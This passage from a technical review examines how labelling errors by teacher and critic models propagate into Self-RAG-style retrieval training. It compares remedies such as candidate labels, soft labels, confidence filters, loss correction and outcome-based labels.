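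Taking a majority vote among several models can also remove mistakes that only one of them makes. Three models that are each 80% accurate, with unrelated mistakes and two possible labels, would reach 89.6% by majority vote. If the same models all failed together on 10% of the items and made their other mistakes independently, the vote would reach only 86.9%, and all three would share about three quarters of the remaining errors. Such overlap is likely, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agreed with each other on disputed support labels far more than either did with the NIST judges. Having a person review the items on which models disagree would not catch shared mistakes, because the models agree when they make the same mistake.

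Xia and colleagues let the teacher give more than one label when it is unsure. In one version of their method, CanDist, the prompt asks for every label that might apply. A small student model then learns which of these candidates is right. It starts by treating them as equally likely. After that, its target for each candidate j in the set S is its own latest probability, rescaled to exclude all other labels:

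$$q_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_{k \in S} p_k}$$

For example, if GPT-4 answers "fully or partially supported" and the student gives the three support labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the student's next targets are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Clear examples elsewhere in the data teach the student to choose between the candidate labels. The method also sets aside items for which the student prefers a label that GPT-4 did not include, and brings them back with the student's label if the student becomes very confident in it.

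Xia and colleagues also proved a condition under which a student trained on the teacher's two likeliest labels classifies all its training items correctly. Let R_{c,i} be the share of items of true class c that carry label i in the data from which the teacher learned. For every class c and every wrong label c′, the condition is

$$R_{c,c'} + \sum_{i \neq c} R_{c,i} < 1$$

The correct label must be more common than any single wrong one, as in Jeong and Chung's theorem, and GPT-4o's labels in the TREC study fail this test too. A student trained on single labels must meet a stricter condition, in which the right-hand side of the inequality is a number below 1. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed input features and errors that are random within a class, and it treats the language model as a simple classifier trained on mislabelled data.

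The experiments used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and small RoBERTa models as students. The table shows accuracy on test items with known labels.

| Labeller | Types of question | Bank customers' requests | Medical abstracts | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2% | 68.9% | 63.4% | 76.5% |
| Student, single labels | 81.0% | 72.4% | 63.5% | 78.4% |
| Student, candidate labels | 87.8% | 76.0% | 64.2% | 81.0% |
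| Student, human labels | 97.8% | 93.3% | 64.5% | 88.5% |

Candidate labels closed about a quarter of the gap between single labels and human ones. The candidates don't account for all of this gain, since a more robust way of training on single labels reached 79.3%. On the question dataset, the candidates included the right label for 89% of the training items, so the student had no correct candidate to choose for the other 11%. GPT-3.5's single label was right for 71% of the items. Pooling the labels from 40 separate samples captured the right label for only 84%, at a much higher cost.

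Among the reflection tokens, the method would suit IsUse best, where GPT-4 could answer "4 or 5", and it might help with IsSup. It helps little with IsRel, which has only two possible labels, so a set containing both rules nothing out.

### Repairs to the critic's labels

The critic could write its probabilities into the corpus instead of a single label. If it gives "relevant" a probability of 0.7, the generator trains towards 0.7 instead of 1. These soft labels preserve the critic's uncertainty but require storing up to five numbers per reflection token. They don't help when the critic gives a high probability to the wrong label.

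Seed labels from the target domain reduce errors caused by distribution shift, but they still contain the teacher's mistakes. In Self-BioRAG, they recovered only about a quarter of the agreement the critic had lost on Retrieve and IsSup.

A confidence filter discards labels that the critic gave a low probability. Unlike Self-BioRAG's format filter, it can remove a wrong label that is correctly formatted. But it also changes the mix of easy and hard sentences. Suppose a corpus has 800 easy sentences with 2% wrong labels and 200 hard ones with 30%. A filter that drops 5% of the easy sentences and 75% of the hard ones cuts the overall error rate from 7.6% to 3.7%. If it removes right and wrong labels at the same rate within each group, 30% of the remaining hard labels are still wrong. Hard sentences now make up 6% of the corpus instead of 20%, although they will be as common as before when the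 generator is used.

Masking a doubtful token would do less damage than deleting the whole example, because the example stays in the corpus and the generator gets no training signal from that token, just as it gets none from the words of a retrieved passage. Neither method catches confident mistakes, which were common among the small relevance judges that Yu and colleagues tested.

Developers can also choose which mistakes a critic should avoid. Xiao and colleagues trained theirs with rewards that penalize false alarms more than missed errors. The critic loses 1.0 point for flagging a correct answer and 0.3 for passing an incorrect one. It earns 0.7 for passing a correct answer and 0.5 for flagging an incorrect one. Under these rewards, flagging an answer has a higher expected score than passing it only if the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds 68%.

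After training, the critic flagged fewer answers, as intended. Across five question sets, its false alarm rate fell from 12.9% to 4.6%, but the share of wrong answers it caught also fell, from 33.1% to 17.7%. Final answers were still about 3 points more accurate than those from the same system without a critic. The untrained critic had lowered accuracy, from 48.6% to 46.8% on one question set and from 51.6% to 48.4% on another. The best balance between false alarms and missed errors depends on the use. For IsSup, a critic that flags this few errors would leave more unsupported sentences marked as supported.

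### Correcting for known error rates

An audit supplies a confusion matrix, and the generator's training can make use of it. As before, let e₊ be the rate at which the critic calls irrelevant passages relevant, and e₋ the rate of the opposite mistake. If g now stands for the generator's probability that a passage really is relevant, the critic should write "relevant" with probability

$$h = (1-e_-)\,g + e_+(1-g)$$

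Loss correction compares h, not g, with the critic's label. The loss is −log h if the critic wrote "relevant" and −log(1 − h) if it wrote "irrelevant". Training pushes h towards the frequency q with which the critic uses "relevant" on similar passages, so g settles at

$$g = \frac{q - e_+}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

In an earlier example, e₊ was 30%, e₋ was 5% and 35% of the passages were relevant, but the generator learned a probability of 53%. With the correction, it learns (0.5275 − 0.30) / 0.65, which is 35%. This result depends on how precisely the audit estimates e₊. If half of 385 audited passages are irrelevant, the margin of error on e₊ is about 6.5 points, and the corrected probability could be from 28% to 41%.

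Errors that follow a pattern are harder to correct. In the earlier example, a critic wrongly marked 200 of 1,000 unsupported sentences "supported", mostly because they shared many words with their passages. Suppose this critic also never rejects a supported sentence.

| Sentences | Probability of "supported" without correction | Corrected with one error rate (20%) | Corrected with separate rates (80% and 5%) |
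|---|---|---|---|
| Many shared words | 80% | 75% | 0% |
| Few shared words | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The right probability is 0% in both rows. Using a single error rate hardly helps where the problem is worst. Using a separate rate for each kind of sentence solves it, but only if the auditor has noticed that shared words matter and has labelled enough sentences of each kind. The calculation also multiplies any error in q by five, because it divides by 1 − 0.8.

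Developers can apply the same formula to a finished generator's probabilities without retraining it, if the generator has learned the critic's label frequencies. Either way, the corpus still contains the same passages, chosen using the critic's labels.

### Letting the teacher label everything

Without a critic, the teacher would label the whole corpus. Asai and colleagues rejected this in 2023 partly because of the cost, which is now a much weaker objection. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At an assumed three cents per label, the roughly 730,000 labels for Self-RAG's corpus would have cost $21,900 in 2023. After three years of such declines, they would cost about $10.

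The estimate may not apply to judging passages. It rests on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a price decline of only 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024, a set of contest mathematics problems. Even at that rate, the labels would now cost about $650.

Falling prices don't resolve the concern about reproducibility, because much of the saving comes from switching models. Roodman and Bye give the example of OpenAI's o3 and its much cheaper successor, GPT-5.6 Luna, which matched o3's score on a science test. A project that keeps moving to the cheapest adequate model can't reproduce its earlier labels. Using a teacher model with openly available weights would solve this, since anyone can keep a copy.

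Removing the critic avoids the mistakes it adds but leaves in any teacher mistakes it would have corrected. Chang and colleagues' student was 2.5 points less accurate than its teacher, GPT-5, so labelling directly with GPT-5 would have been more accurate. But Xia and colleagues' students were about two points more accurate than GPT-3.5, even when trained on its single labels. An audit of a few hundred items would show whether the critic is more accurate than its teacher.

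One published comparison comes close to testing a shorter chain. *Augmenting Multimodal LLMs with Self-Reflective Tokens for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (Cocchi, Moratelli et al., 2024) introduces ReflectiVA, which answers questions about images using Wikipedia. ReflectiVA has tokens for retrieval and relevance, and its relevance labels pass through three models, as in Self-RAG. GPT-4 labelled passages for about 85,000 examples, an intermediate model learned from those examples, and that model's labels helped to build 5.4 million examples for the final model.

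For comparison, Cocchi and colleagues trained a single model on labels that Llama 3.1 had given to the full dataset. It answered 30.7% of questions correctly on one benchmark and 28.5% on another, while ReflectiVA reached 35.5% and 40.1%. The comparison also replaced GPT-4 with a different teacher, so it doesn't show that a longer chain is better. The intermediate model also saw the images, whereas GPT-4 read only captions written by other models, so the intermediate model had information it could use to correct GPT-4's labels.

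### Where later systems get their labels

ReflectiVA avoids some labelling errors by assigning labels according to where a question or passage comes from. Questions from two encyclopedic datasets always get the token for retrieval, and general image instructions always get the token for no retrieval. For each encyclopedic question, the final model is trained on one relevant passage and two irrelevant ones. The relevant passage is the one the intermediate model rated most likely to be relevant. One irrelevant passage comes from the same article. The other comes from a different article, so no model has to judge it. This gives the final model far more negative examples than Self-RAG's selection rule would leave. The retrieval rule is crude because it marks every encyclopedic question as needing a search, even if the model could answer without one.

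In Open-RAG, Islam and colleagues reused Self-RAG's 150,000 labelled training pairs and its Llama 2-7B critic. They added 28,000 examples built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two passages. HotpotQA already includes relevance annotations, so the critic labelled only the other reflection tokens.

To label support on these questions, Open-RAG marks an answer "fully supported" if every passage passes the critic's check individually, and "partially supported" otherwise. This rule can introduce systematic errors, because two useful passages can still fail to support an answer. When Open-RAG runs, it can avoid depending on the Retrieve token by drafting an answer without searching, then searching if the probabilities of the words in the draft are too low.

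In *RAG-Critic*, Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025) changed the labels. They collected errors that RAG systems make, arranged them in a hierarchy, and trained a critic on broad categories before narrower ones. Categories based on real errors may fit better than a scale fixed in advance, but narrower categories are also easier for a labeller to confuse.

RAG-Critic and CRITIC-R1 both run the critic alongside the generator. A wrong verdict can still spoil an answer, but it doesn't become part of the generator's training. Developers can also replace the critic without retraining the generator, but they have to run a second model for every question.

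### Labels from outcomes

*Knowing You Don't Know* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes SIM-RAG, a system that trains its critic without a teacher's judgement. A language model practises on questions with known answers. After each round of searching, it writes an answer and a short rationale. A program labels the attempt "accept" if the answer matches the known one and "reject" if it doesn't, and the model then searches again. A small critic learns to predict these labels from the question, passages, answer and rationale. In use, the critic decides whether to return an answer or continue searching.

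Yang and colleagues compared a critic of 783 million parameters with GPT-4 as the critic, using GPT-4 to write the answers in both cases. The two critics did about equally well on TriviaQA, where one passage is usually enough. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several passages, the small critic led to substantially better answers. Exact-match scores with the small critic were 77.3% on TriviaQA, 37.0% on HotpotQA and 44.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was overconfident as a critic and accepted too many wrong answers.

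The small critic had also trained on the kind of questions it was tested on, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. The result therefore doesn't show that outcome labels are better than GPT-4's labels. Testing that would require training the same small critic on each set of labels.

Another test of SIM-RAG gives a rare estimate of how much a critic's mistakes reduce accuracy. On 500 HotpotQA questions, Llama 3 answered 20% correctly without searching, and SIM-RAG with the small critic answered about 30% correctly. With a perfect critic, which was given the right answers, SIM-RAG reached 47%. The real critic achieved a little over a third of that possible gain. No real critic could achieve all of it, because the perfect one also detects lucky guesses.

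The main objection to outcome labels is that they accept lucky guesses. A model can give the right answer from memory after reading a passage that doesn't support it, and the program will still write "accept". Suppose that in 1,000 attempts the passages support the right answer 400 times, and the model answers correctly in 360 of those cases. If it also gets a quarter of the other 600 right, 150 of the 510 accepted answers have no support. All 510 "accept" labels would be accurate as labels for correctness, but 29% of them would be false as IsSup labels. Comparing text can also reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Xiao and colleagues add that an outcome label doesn't show which step of a failed attempt went wrong.

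Outcome labels would suit Retrieve much better. A developer could run the generator on each question with and without passages, and write "yes" where only the answer with passages is correct. This label depends on whether that generator can answer without passages, which can't be determined from the question alone, whether by GPT-4 or a separate critic. However, the method requires questions with short, known answers, and most of Self-RAG's corpus is general instructions without them.
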